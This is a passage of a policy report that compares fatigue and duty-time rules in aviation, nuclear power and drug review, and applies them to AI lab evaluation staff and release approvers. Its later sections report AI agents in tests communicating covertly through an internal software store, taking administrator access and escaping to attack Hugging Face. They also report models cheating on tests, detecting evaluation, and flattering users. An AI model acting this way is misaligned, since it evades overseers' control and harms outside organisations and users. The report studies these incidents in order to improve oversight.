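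FAA lawyers Bury and Griffith (2015) explained in *Aircraft Dispatcher Duty Time* that one purpose of the 10-hour duty limit is to give dispatchers adequate time to rest. They counted training and office work for the airline as duty, which Part 117's weekly limits for pilots can leave out. But the dispatcher limit doesn't change with the time of day. A dispatcher could also work 10 hours, rest for eight and work another six, which makes 16 hours of duty in 24. Airlines that fly only charters are exempt, even if they use dispatchers.

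Congress limits the hours of people who do similar work on the railways. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on duty hours of dispatching service employees* allows them to work up to nine hours in a 24-hour period at an office with two or more shifts, and up to 12 at an office with one. In an emergency, they may work four more hours a day on up to three days in seven.

### Air traffic controllers

The 10-hour limit for tower controllers is older than most research on sleep loss. Regulators introduced it in 1940 and based it on the dispatchers' limit, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Civil Air Regulations* (1940). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum hours* still has almost the same wording.

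The FAA, which employs most US controllers, sets stricter limits in an internal order. In April 2024, after a panel of scientists reported on controllers' fatigue, the head of the FAA ordered at least 10 hours off before every shift and 12 before a midnight shift. The FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* contains these rules. It also requires at least 12 hours off after a midnight shift and allows at most six shifts without a day off.

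FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift for all of 2026, which leaves controllers with the ordinary 10 hours. The FAA and the controllers' union had agreed to the change. FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* quotes the agency as saying it would give managers more flexibility to staff busy evenings.

Under the order, a controller who works an eight-hour day shift before an eight-hour midnight shift may not start the day shift before 5:30 a.m., so it ends at 1:30 p.m. at the earliest. The 12-hour break was awkward for schedulers because the controller could not return until 1:30 a.m., whereas a 10-hour break allows the midnight shift to start at 11:30 p.m. With either break, the controller has to sleep in the afternoon or evening, and the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the evening.

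The change affects a common schedule that controllers call the "rattler". Cheng, an official of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, explains in *Fatigue is still a safety risk for air travel* that it fits five shifts of eight hours each into four days, and that controllers finish the rotation by working a day shift and then returning for a night shift. Cheng also cites a NASA study in which 70 percent of controllers said they had nearly dozed off at work. The union and the FAA have agreed to review the fatigue this kind of rotation causes before they settle the 2027 schedules.

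Controllers sometimes get less rest than the rules require. A 2013 audit, *FAA Air Traffic Controller Scheduling Practices*, examined 32,814 shifts by 403 controllers and found 279 cases in which a controller had less than the required nine hours off between an evening shift and a day shift. That is less than 1 percent of all the shifts, but the rate was higher among the shifts to which the nine-hour rule applied. In May 2024 the FAA told staff that the scientists' report had again identified violations.

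The FAA has also begun to make it easier for controllers to nap. Supervisors previously had to stop controllers from sleeping whenever they had duties assigned. Since August 2026, the FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026) has required supervisors to prevent sleep only in areas where people are controlling aircraft. The FAA and the union had agreed that controllers could nap during longer rest breaks if staffing and workload allowed.

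### Mechanics and inspectors

Mechanics have much weaker protection. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, in force in August 2026, requires only 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent within a calendar month. The same minimum covers inspectors, because aviation law counts inspection as maintenance. Read literally, the rule doesn't limit work during the other 144 hours of the week.

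DOM Magazine's *Maintenance Duty Time* calls duty limits for mechanics "practically non-existent". It also objects that the FAA tried to require a weekly day off through a legal interpretation instead of proposing a new rule. The FAA Safety Team's *Working to Your Limit* (2011) acknowledges that mechanics often work nights and weekends but are rarely included in programmes to fight fatigue.

The same regulations protect an inspector's independence in detail. An airline must identify the repairs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and have a qualified person inspect each one. Nobody may inspect their own work. The airline must also separate inspection from other maintenance and make sure work interrupted by a shift change is finished before the aircraft flies.

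Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector's decision. A maintenance manager who needs the aircraft back in service therefore cannot overrule an inspector alone. This protection ends at the top of the organisation, where one person may be responsible for both safety and schedule. OpenAI's chief executive is in a similar position when deciding on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

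Another rule addresses the risk that one person will make the same mistake twice. On twin-engined aircraft that fly far from any airport, airlines normally may not service the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot avoid it, they must use two technicians or have a second qualified person directly supervise the first. In either case, they must then test the work. A tired technician could still make an error, but it is less likely to disable both engines.

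### Engineers who certify a design

There appears to be no duty limit for the engineers who certify that an aircraft design meets safety standards. Many of them work for the manufacturer. The FAA authorises companies such as Boeing to certify parts of their own designs through a unit of employees who act for the agency.

This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers, according to a congressional finding cited in the paper, and shorter hours would not have given those engineers more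 authority.

Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published figures from the survey in its 2020 report on the aircraft. Of those who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not show whether the perceived pressure changed any decision.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law aimed at this pressure. The FAA must now approve the engineers a manufacturer selects for the unit and assign advisers to them. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* prohibits supervisors at companies that make large aircraft from interfering with these engineers' work for the FAA. Supervisors who do so can face a civil penalty.

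The law defines interference in two ways. One is blatant behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the engineer improperly. Polite daily reminders from a manager about the delivery date would probably not meet this high bar. The other is giving engineers additional duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. Counting this as interference offers some protection against overload, but it does not limit how long an engineer may work or guarantee a minimum time for a review.

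Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to give their safety staff similar independence, including the authority to delay a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to launch. Their evidence comes from three disasters (the 737 MAX, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident), which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how pressure leads to failure but not how often.

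Outside reviewers also need protection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for research on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They point out that AI developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. An auditor with no financial ties can still do a poor job if the developer allows too little time.

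### Nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more thorough fatigue rule than any the FAA applies to ground staff. It adopted the rule in 2008, as Subpart I of 10 CFR Part 26, and amended it in 2011. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months, so the rule's details may change.

The limits on hours cover five groups at a plant:

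- people who operate important safety equipment or direct its operation on site;
- people who maintain that equipment or direct its maintenance on site;
- radiation-protection and chemistry staff needed on each shift for emergencies;
- fire brigade members who must understand how a fire could affect a safe shutdown;
- armed guards and certain other security staff.

Some of this work is checking, such as the routine equipment tests and post-repair tests that count as maintenance. The NRC's definition of "directing" is also useful for thinking about approval. It covers someone directly involved in a job who either is ultimately responsible for making sure it is done correctly or makes technical decisions that nobody will review afterwards. An engineer whose calculations are later reviewed in an office would not normally qualify.

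People in these groups may work at most 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have a 10-hour break between shifts, or eight hours if a crew is changing its shift pattern, and a 34-hour break in every nine days. Plants must also prevent cumulative fatigue, either by giving a minimum number of days off or by limiting work to an average of 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

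The daily maximum is six hours longer than a dispatcher's. The longer-term limits restrict working hours more, but the rule relaxes them when a plant shuts down for refuelling or repairs. Such an outage resembles a release sprint, because every day of delay costs the company money. For the first 60 days, the rule requires only one day off in seven for maintenance staff working on the outage, though the 72-hour weekly cap still applies.

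A plant can waive the limits for an individual, but a senior manager must first decide that this is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem or to keep the site secure. Finishing an outage on schedule is not enough reason. A trained supervisor must then assess the person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor considers the person's working hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of day and what a tired person could get wrong. The plant must record its reasons and report its waivers to the NRC every year.

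Fatigue assessments cover everyone with unescorted access to the protected part of a plant, including many people whose hours the NRC does not cap. A plant must assess someone who seems impaired or who reports being too tired to work safely, unless it sends that person home for a 10-hour break. It must also assess people after certain accidents. To keep the assessment independent, the person who noticed the problem may not carry it out. After an accident, people who directed the work or approved a waiver for those involved may not carry it out either.

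The assessor may not conclude that someone is fit just because their hours were legal, so under this rule Colgan could not have shown that its pilots were fit to fly by defending their schedule. But the NRC relies on supervisors to make a judgement that airlines told the FAA nobody could make reliably. The supervisors do at least have a work history to consult.

### Rested reviewers with a deadline

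A well-rested reviewer can still rush. The best evidence comes from drug approvals, where officials review trial results before deciding whether a company may sell a drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications within fixed periods. The original targets were 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, and the FDA later shortened the standard period to 10 months.

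Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before these deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
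| Given a "black box" safety warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form of the drug discontinued by the maker | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. All three intervals are above 1, but they are wide because these outcomes are rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The third outcome is also a weak measure of safety, since companies stop selling products for commercial reasons as well.

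FDA staff objected that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and reported that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but maintained that the association held. The dispute over dates matters because there were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result.

Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer. If trial results are unclear, reviewers may need all the time available, and the drug may turn out to be riskier however carefully they work. The approval date would then reflect the difficulty of the application rather than a rushed review.

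This explanation is less convincing for the deadlines that Cohen, Gurun and Li studied in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, although no law requires a decision by then. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with significantly more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. They think officials try to finish pending applications before these dates and review them less strictly.

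An approaching holiday does not make a drug more dangerous, so the timing is better evidence of rushing here than it was in the earlier study. But reviewers may choose to finish certain kinds of application before a holiday, and reports of harm depend partly on how many people take a drug and how much publicity it gets. Neither study measured how long the reviewers had worked or slept. Reviewers hurrying to finish work in December may also be tired, so even these results cannot fully separate haste from fatigue.

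If haste is the cause, limiting reviewers' hours could make the problem worse, as shorter shifts may have done in the ROSTERS hospitals. Moving the deadline is a more direct remedy. The FDA can extend a review by three months if a company submits a major amendment. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has begun 60 days after the application arrives. The deadline is for a decision, so the FDA can also meet it by refusing approval until the company fixes a problem.

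### Why some jobs have limits on hours

Regulators have limited working hours mostly in jobs where someone must stay alert through a shift and a mistake can do harm before anyone catches it. These workers include air traffic controllers, dispatchers following a flight, and the people who operate or guard a nuclear plant. They cannot put off a decision until morning, and their employers already record when they start and finish.

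When someone else can examine a repair, report or recommendation before it is used, regulators have more often protected the independence of the people producing it, or the time they have. Inspectors may not check their own work, supervisors may not threaten certification engineers, and drug reviewers can sometimes take longer. The main worry in these jobs has been that someone with an interest in the answer will influence it, or that people will have too little time to reach it properly.

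This is an inference from the rules, and the rules for mechanics only partly fit it. Both nuclear and aviation maintenance can be inspected afterwards, yet the NRC caps the hours of people who maintain safety equipment, while the FAA hardly limits aircraft mechanics' hours. The FAA's rule for mechanics dates from the 1960s, and the lack of a stricter one may reflect history and cost more than any finding that tired mechanics are safe. For the same reason, the lack of a limit for certification engineers is not evidence that fatigue does not affect them.

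Most evaluation staff at an AI company resemble inspectors or drug reviewers, but the NRC's question of whether anyone will review a technical decision afterwards may be a better guide than job title to whose hours to limit. An analyst whose results will be reviewed by two rested colleagues needs a limit less than the last person to judge the evidence before a model is released.

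## What is known about working hours and release decisions at AI labs

Whether evaluation staff and release approvers need protection from fatigue depends partly on how tired they already are. Most of the public evidence comes from employees, many of them unnamed, and much of it concerns deadlines or company culture more than sleep. The sources differ in how far an outsider can check them:

| Kind of evidence | What it covers | Reason for caution |
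|---|---|---|
| Unnamed employees | Long weeks, short test periods, pressure to launch | Readers cannot check the person's job or motives |
| Named employees | Pace of launches, safety culture, occasionally their own hours | Several left in protest or are in dispute with the company |
| Company statements | Replies to criticism | The company has an interest in reassuring people |
| Incident reports | When alerts came and what staff decided | The company may be investigating itself |

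None of these sources includes measurements of sleep, alertness or errors, which would be the strongest evidence.

### Reported working hours

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours of work a week. One former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks and described weekend work, regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

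These accounts don't show that the people working those hours were testing models for safety or approving releases. It is also unclear how many people described 90-hour weeks, or how often such sprints happen. Articles in other outlets, including Andersen's *AI skulle ge mer fritid* (2026) in Sweden and Lianhe Zaobao's *AI能带来四天工作制？* in Singapore, drew on the same BBC report and add no witnesses.

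Some details also changed as outlets retold the story. Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026) gives 50 to 60 hours as a normal week at OpenAI. TechSpot instead reports that the former OpenAI employee works those hours at another AI company.

The reported weeks are long by the standards of other safety-critical jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits some nuclear plant workers to 72 hours in seven days, and American hospital residents may work up to 80 hours a week. A 90-hour week leaves about 11 hours a day outside work. Eight hours of sleep would leave about three for meals, travel and family, so many people would probably sleep less.

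But working hours are a poor measure of sleep. Interns in the iCOMPARE trial worked under that 80-hour limit and still averaged about seven hours of sleep a night. The sleep an AI company's employees lose in a sprint depends on whether they spread the work over seven days or work through some nights, and their recovery depends on the time off they get afterwards, which TechSpot's report does not mention.

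Few people have described their own hours on the record. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spoken publicly about working 90-hour weeks. This account is third-hand, and he may have been describing an earlier period. It still matters because of his position. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times article from September 2026, reports that employees say Brockman and the chief information security officer make many of the day-to-day security decisions.

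Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that other internal systems then failed more often, and that engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. His sleep and health have improved since he left. Google declined to comment. He was describing work to keep systems running, not model testing.

Long hours are also common at smaller AI companies. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*, describes start-ups that expect 12 hours a day, six days a week. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that working 80 or more hours a week was becoming the norm at AI start-ups. These reports make the BBC's accounts more plausible, but they contain little information about evaluation staff at the companies that build the most capable models.

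AI tools could shorten these weeks, but an eight-month study of technology workers by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people worked both faster and for longer each day with AI, according to Andersen. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they also took on more tasks and risked burnout. In another study, cited by InternetUA, some workers saved up to 11 hours a week with AI but spent about 6.5 of them setting up and maintaining the tools and correcting mistakes. Neither study was about evaluation staff. If the pattern holds for them, automating tests would give them more rest only if managers did not fill the saved time with more tests.

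### Days instead of weeks to test a model

There is better evidence that companies have shortened test periods. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three unnamed people said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet the launch date its leaders had set. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

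OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team, responsible for the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed".

Both sides agree on how long the tests took, so this fact is more reliable than most claims about conditions at AI labs. They disagree about whether the timing made the testing worse, which an outsider cannot judge without seeing the work.

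The representative also said that the team practised the tests for weeks before the model was ready and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be available, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative added that the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of the model, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI could therefore have acted on a bad result without cancelling the launch.

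These preparations helped the people running the tests more than the people interpreting them. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he cannot confirm the Post's account of them, but his remark is a reason to think the rush was not an isolated case.

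In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation can reduce the time it takes to run a test, but it does less to reduce the time someone needs to understand an unexpected result.

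Outside testers made a similar complaint in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* cites unnamed testers who said they were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the problem arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers who want to keep it have to "stay on their good side". He also said models increasingly cheat on tests and can tell when someone is evaluating them. Testers therefore have less time to interpret more difficult results.

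Outside testers often have to share a single connection to a model, with capped usage. Once they reach the cap, working through the night won't get them more results, so a short test period mainly reduces the number of tests rather than making testers more tired.

None of these reports gives the hours that testers worked. A shorter test period causes fatigue if the same people still have to do the same work, but it can also lead them to drop tests or check results less carefully. The studies of drug approvals suggest that such haste may do harm even when nobody is tired.

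### Employees' accounts of pressure to launch

Of the named witnesses, David Robinson probably had the job closest to judging evidence for a release. He resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the company's safety reports, including the one for its Astra model, as the blogger thezvi noted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

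Robinson wrote of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If that is accurate, staff may have little time to recover between launches, and the sleep experiments suggest that one long night does not always make up for a week of short sleep. But his main criticism was that OpenAI relies on finding problems after release, which a company with well-rested staff could also do. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

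Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two other employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the New York Times article. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures after that.

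The New York Times saw messages containing the warning, so this account does not depend only on the employees' memories. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously and recognised that it needed to improve its practices faster.

Current employees may be reluctant to talk. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and three safety staff it had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They claimed that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

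Whichever side is right, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing. A lack of complaints about fatigue would then be as hard to interpret as a lack of fatigue reports at an airline.

### Staff decisions before the Hugging Face attack

In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to technical problems involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in supporting software, some of their test tasks may have been impossible, and they found an unexpected way to communicate with each other. OpenAI does not list fatigue, long hours or a shortage of staff among the causes.

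But staff decisions also mattered. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

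OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incidents had not recognised the message board's significance when responders dealt with the store in early July.

A tired person might well have made the decision of 27 June, but rested staff could easily have made it too. Investigators who followed the NTSB's method would also have to consider other good explanations. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of its kind, so the staff had no precedent to warn them. The company has since begun to define which warning signs require action and who may stop a test, which suggests that the rules had been unclear.

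A fatigue investigator would also look at when the alerts came. Going by the dates in OpenAI's report, the first came on a Saturday and the second on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. The alert that led OpenAI to shut the tests down came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. That time is within the window of circadian low. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

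These times do not show that anyone was tired. OpenAI may have had rested staff on duty in another time zone, and responders needed time to investigate. To tell whether the responders were tired, an investigator would need the duty roster and an account of how they had slept over the previous few days.

OpenAI may not have asked these questions. The company said the report focused on technical lessons and that it was still examining the processes behind its detection and response. The report doesn't mention fatigue, but this doesn't show that staff were rested. The report also covers only one company's incident. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

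OpenAI's explanation partly matches that of the employees who had warned executives about monitoring. The company wrote that its automated monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work and not on research such as training and tests. It calculated that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The employees' account suggests that the gap remained because executives were rushing to release models, while OpenAI says its safeguards had to catch up with the models' abilities. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves fatigue.

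The new system will probably increase night work, because the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a sensible rule for someone who has just woken up, because the default when they are unsure is to pause.

### When testers were right and OpenAI released the update anyway

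Testers can also notice a problem and fail to change the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

Before the release, some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

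This failure can be explained without fatigue. The testers were alert enough to notice the problem, and the decision-makers knew about their doubts but gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Better-rested staff would still have lacked the missing test. Unlike an airline's inspectors, OpenAI's testers could only give an opinion, although the company said afterwards that it would take such opinions more seriously.

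### What nobody has reported

To find out whether fatigue affects release decisions, researchers would need to know how long evaluation staff and release approvers sleep during a sprint, how alert they are, and how their error rates change with the hours they work. None of these journalists, former employees or companies has given figures for any of this. The reports of 90-hour weeks also do not show whether staff worked those hours while they were interpreting test results or deciding on a release.

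Sleep and alertness would be fairly easy to measure with the methods airlines use. Errors would be harder to find than they were in the Boston hospital trial, because an evaluation that fails to elicit a dangerous capability can give the same result as an evaluation of a safe model. To find them, a second team would have to repeat a sample of evaluations without knowing how long the first team had been working.

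## What duty limits and fatigue management could look like at an AI lab

There are no measurements of fatigue among the people who test AI models, so AI companies have no evidence-based limit on testers' hours to copy. The FAA also had little evidence for some of the numbers in Part 117. An AI company could likewise start with provisional limits that suit each job and adjust them as it collects data.

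### Existing proposals

No published proposal appears to set duty limits for evaluation staff or release approvers. The closest is *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention it requires, because people who approve one action after another stop examining them. The paper recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. But it covers people who oversee agents in everyday use, and it does not suggest a maximum number of hours.

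Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, runs a fatigue programme for the staff who supervise its road tests. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues explain in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that it grew out of tests in 2012 and 2013, when Google employees sat behind the wheel of early versions of the cars and some fell asleep. Cameras recorded careless behaviour in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of those under 15 minutes. The programme now has 20 countermeasures, including training, fatigue reports, alertness checks during drives and schedules that adapt to the results. Watching a car drive itself is closer to monitoring a live system than to judging test results, so only part of the programme would transfer to an AI lab.

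*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists permanent rush work among the preconditions of disaster that are widespread in the technology industry. The design below is an illustration that takes most of its numbers from aviation, and nobody has tested it at an AI company.

### Four jobs with different risks

Testers set up the test environment, get the model to do its best, and notice when something breaks. When tired, they might skip an optional rerun or overlook a faulty tool, and either mistake can make a model look safer than it is. Other mistakes can do harm immediately. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Setting up a test can usually wait until morning,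 but once it is running, someone has to be ready to stop it. A daily limit on hours suits this job, and a second person should check the set-up before a risky test begins.

Analysts who interpret results read logs, decide whether a low score reflects the model or a flaw in the test, and draft a finding. The sleep experiments suggest that tired analysts would remember less of what they read and be slow to change a conclusion when the facts changed. This work can nearly always wait a night, so the most useful protection is rest before an analyst signs a finding. A second reader who forms a view independently would also help.

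Release approvers and their advisers rely on other people's summaries, and when tired they may not ask about a doubtful test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two measures for people who approve agents' actions, and both would also work for releases. Approvers would record their own view before seeing the recommendation, and would have to answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The closest tool in aviation is the statement of fitness that pilots sign before each flight. A cap on weekly hours would be hard to enforce on a chief executive, but a company could still bar them from approving a release without a night's rest. Except in rare cases such as an urgent security fix, a release can wait, although waiting costs money.

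Staff on call for incidents may have to judge an alert minutes after waking, when sleep inertia is at its worst. Part 117's on-call limits fit this job with little change. They allow at most 14 hours on call, and at most 16 hours of on-call time and work combined. A company could also let any responder, however tired, pause a system, but require a rested person to restart it.

| Job | Can the work wait? | Main protection |
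|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Setting up can; supervising a risky test cannot | Daily limit, second check of the set-up |
| Interpreting results | Almost always | Rest before signing, independent second reader |
| Approving a release | Almost always, at a commercial cost | Rest and a statement of fitness before signing |
| Responding on call | No | On-call limits, authority to pause |

### A small set of rules

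A company could start with six rules:

- Nobody works more than 10 hours a day, 60 hours in any seven days or 190 hours in any 28 days, and everyone gets 30 consecutive hours off in any seven days. All work counts, including meetings and messages.
- A manager outside the launch team may extend one person's day by up to two hours, once in any seven days, if something unexpected happens. The manager records the reason, and the extension may not break the weekly limit.
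- Nobody signs a finding or approves a release without at least 10 consecutive hours off on each of the previous two nights. Nobody signs between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.
- Anyone may declare themselves unfit to continue or to sign, without any effect on pay, bonuses or performance reviews. The company then finds a rested replacement or postpones the work.
- Anyone who hands over unfinished work writes down what they have tested, which results are doubtful, what remains to be done and what would change the conclusion. The person taking over repeats it in their own words.
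- Evaluation staff have at least 20 working days with a near-final model before the release decision. They get at least five more if the company changes the model substantially or someone finds a fault that undermines important results.

The daily limit is the same as a flight dispatcher's, and the weekly and 28-day limits come from Part 117. The two nights of rest before signing are a precaution in case one night is not enough to recover from a sprint.

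The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority, which runs an underground physics laboratory, already requires a documented and approved risk assessment when people work more than 12.5 hours (*Fatigue Management Standard*, 2026). It also considers fatigue when it investigates incidents.

The right to declare oneself unfit will achieve little if staff are afraid to use it. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a record of expert workshops, the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. A bonus for teams with no fatigue declarations would have the same effect. At the same workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that fear of seeming incompetent also stops people from speaking up. That fear may be strong at a company whose leaders work 90-hour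 weeks.

The minimum test period comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The period starts with a near-final model because testing only the final version leaves little time to act on the results. Testing at that stage would still miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

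### An invented two-week sprint

Suppose an analyst has had a near-final model for 11 working days when a two-week sprint begins. The company plans to decide on the release on the second Friday. At 6 p.m. on the second Thursday, a colleague discovers that a faulty tool caused most of the model's failures on cyberattack tasks. These are the analyst's invented working hours, including breaks:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
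|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no limits | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 90 |
| Week 1, with the rules | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 58 |
| Week 2, no limits | 13 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Week 2, with the rules | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Without limits, the analyst works from 9 a.m. on Thursday until 3 a.m. on Friday, returns six hours later and signs the finding that afternoon. By then the analyst has worked about 154 hours in 12 days without a day off, and has had about 15 working hours to reconsider two weeks of results.

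With the rules, the analyst gets a two-hour extension on Thursday, uses the evening to list the results the fault affects, and stops at 9 p.m., having worked exactly 60 hours in the past seven days. Retesting starts on Friday. Because the fault undermines important results, the team gets five more working days, and the company cannot decide until the following Friday. The 28-day limit leaves the analyst about 41 hours a week for the two weeks after the sprint, enough for a normal week of retesting but not for another sprint.

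The test-period rule would have postponed the decision by a week even if the analyst could work around the clock, so the limits on hours did not cause the delay. The limits affect how rested the analyst is when the fault is discovered.

Under the limits, the analyst works 108 hours in the sprint instead of 156, so a team of nine would have to grow to 13 to work the same total hours. A smaller increase might be enough if the longest hours achieve little. AEI's *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI's Weakest Link* (2025) cites research by the economist John Pencavel, who found that output per hour falls steeply after about 50 hours a week. Beyond 55 to 60 hours, extra work reduced total output because people spent so long fixing mistakes. But Pencavel studied munitions workers in the First World War, and the threshold could differ for people who analyse test results.

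### Why 90 hours and 60 hours measure different things

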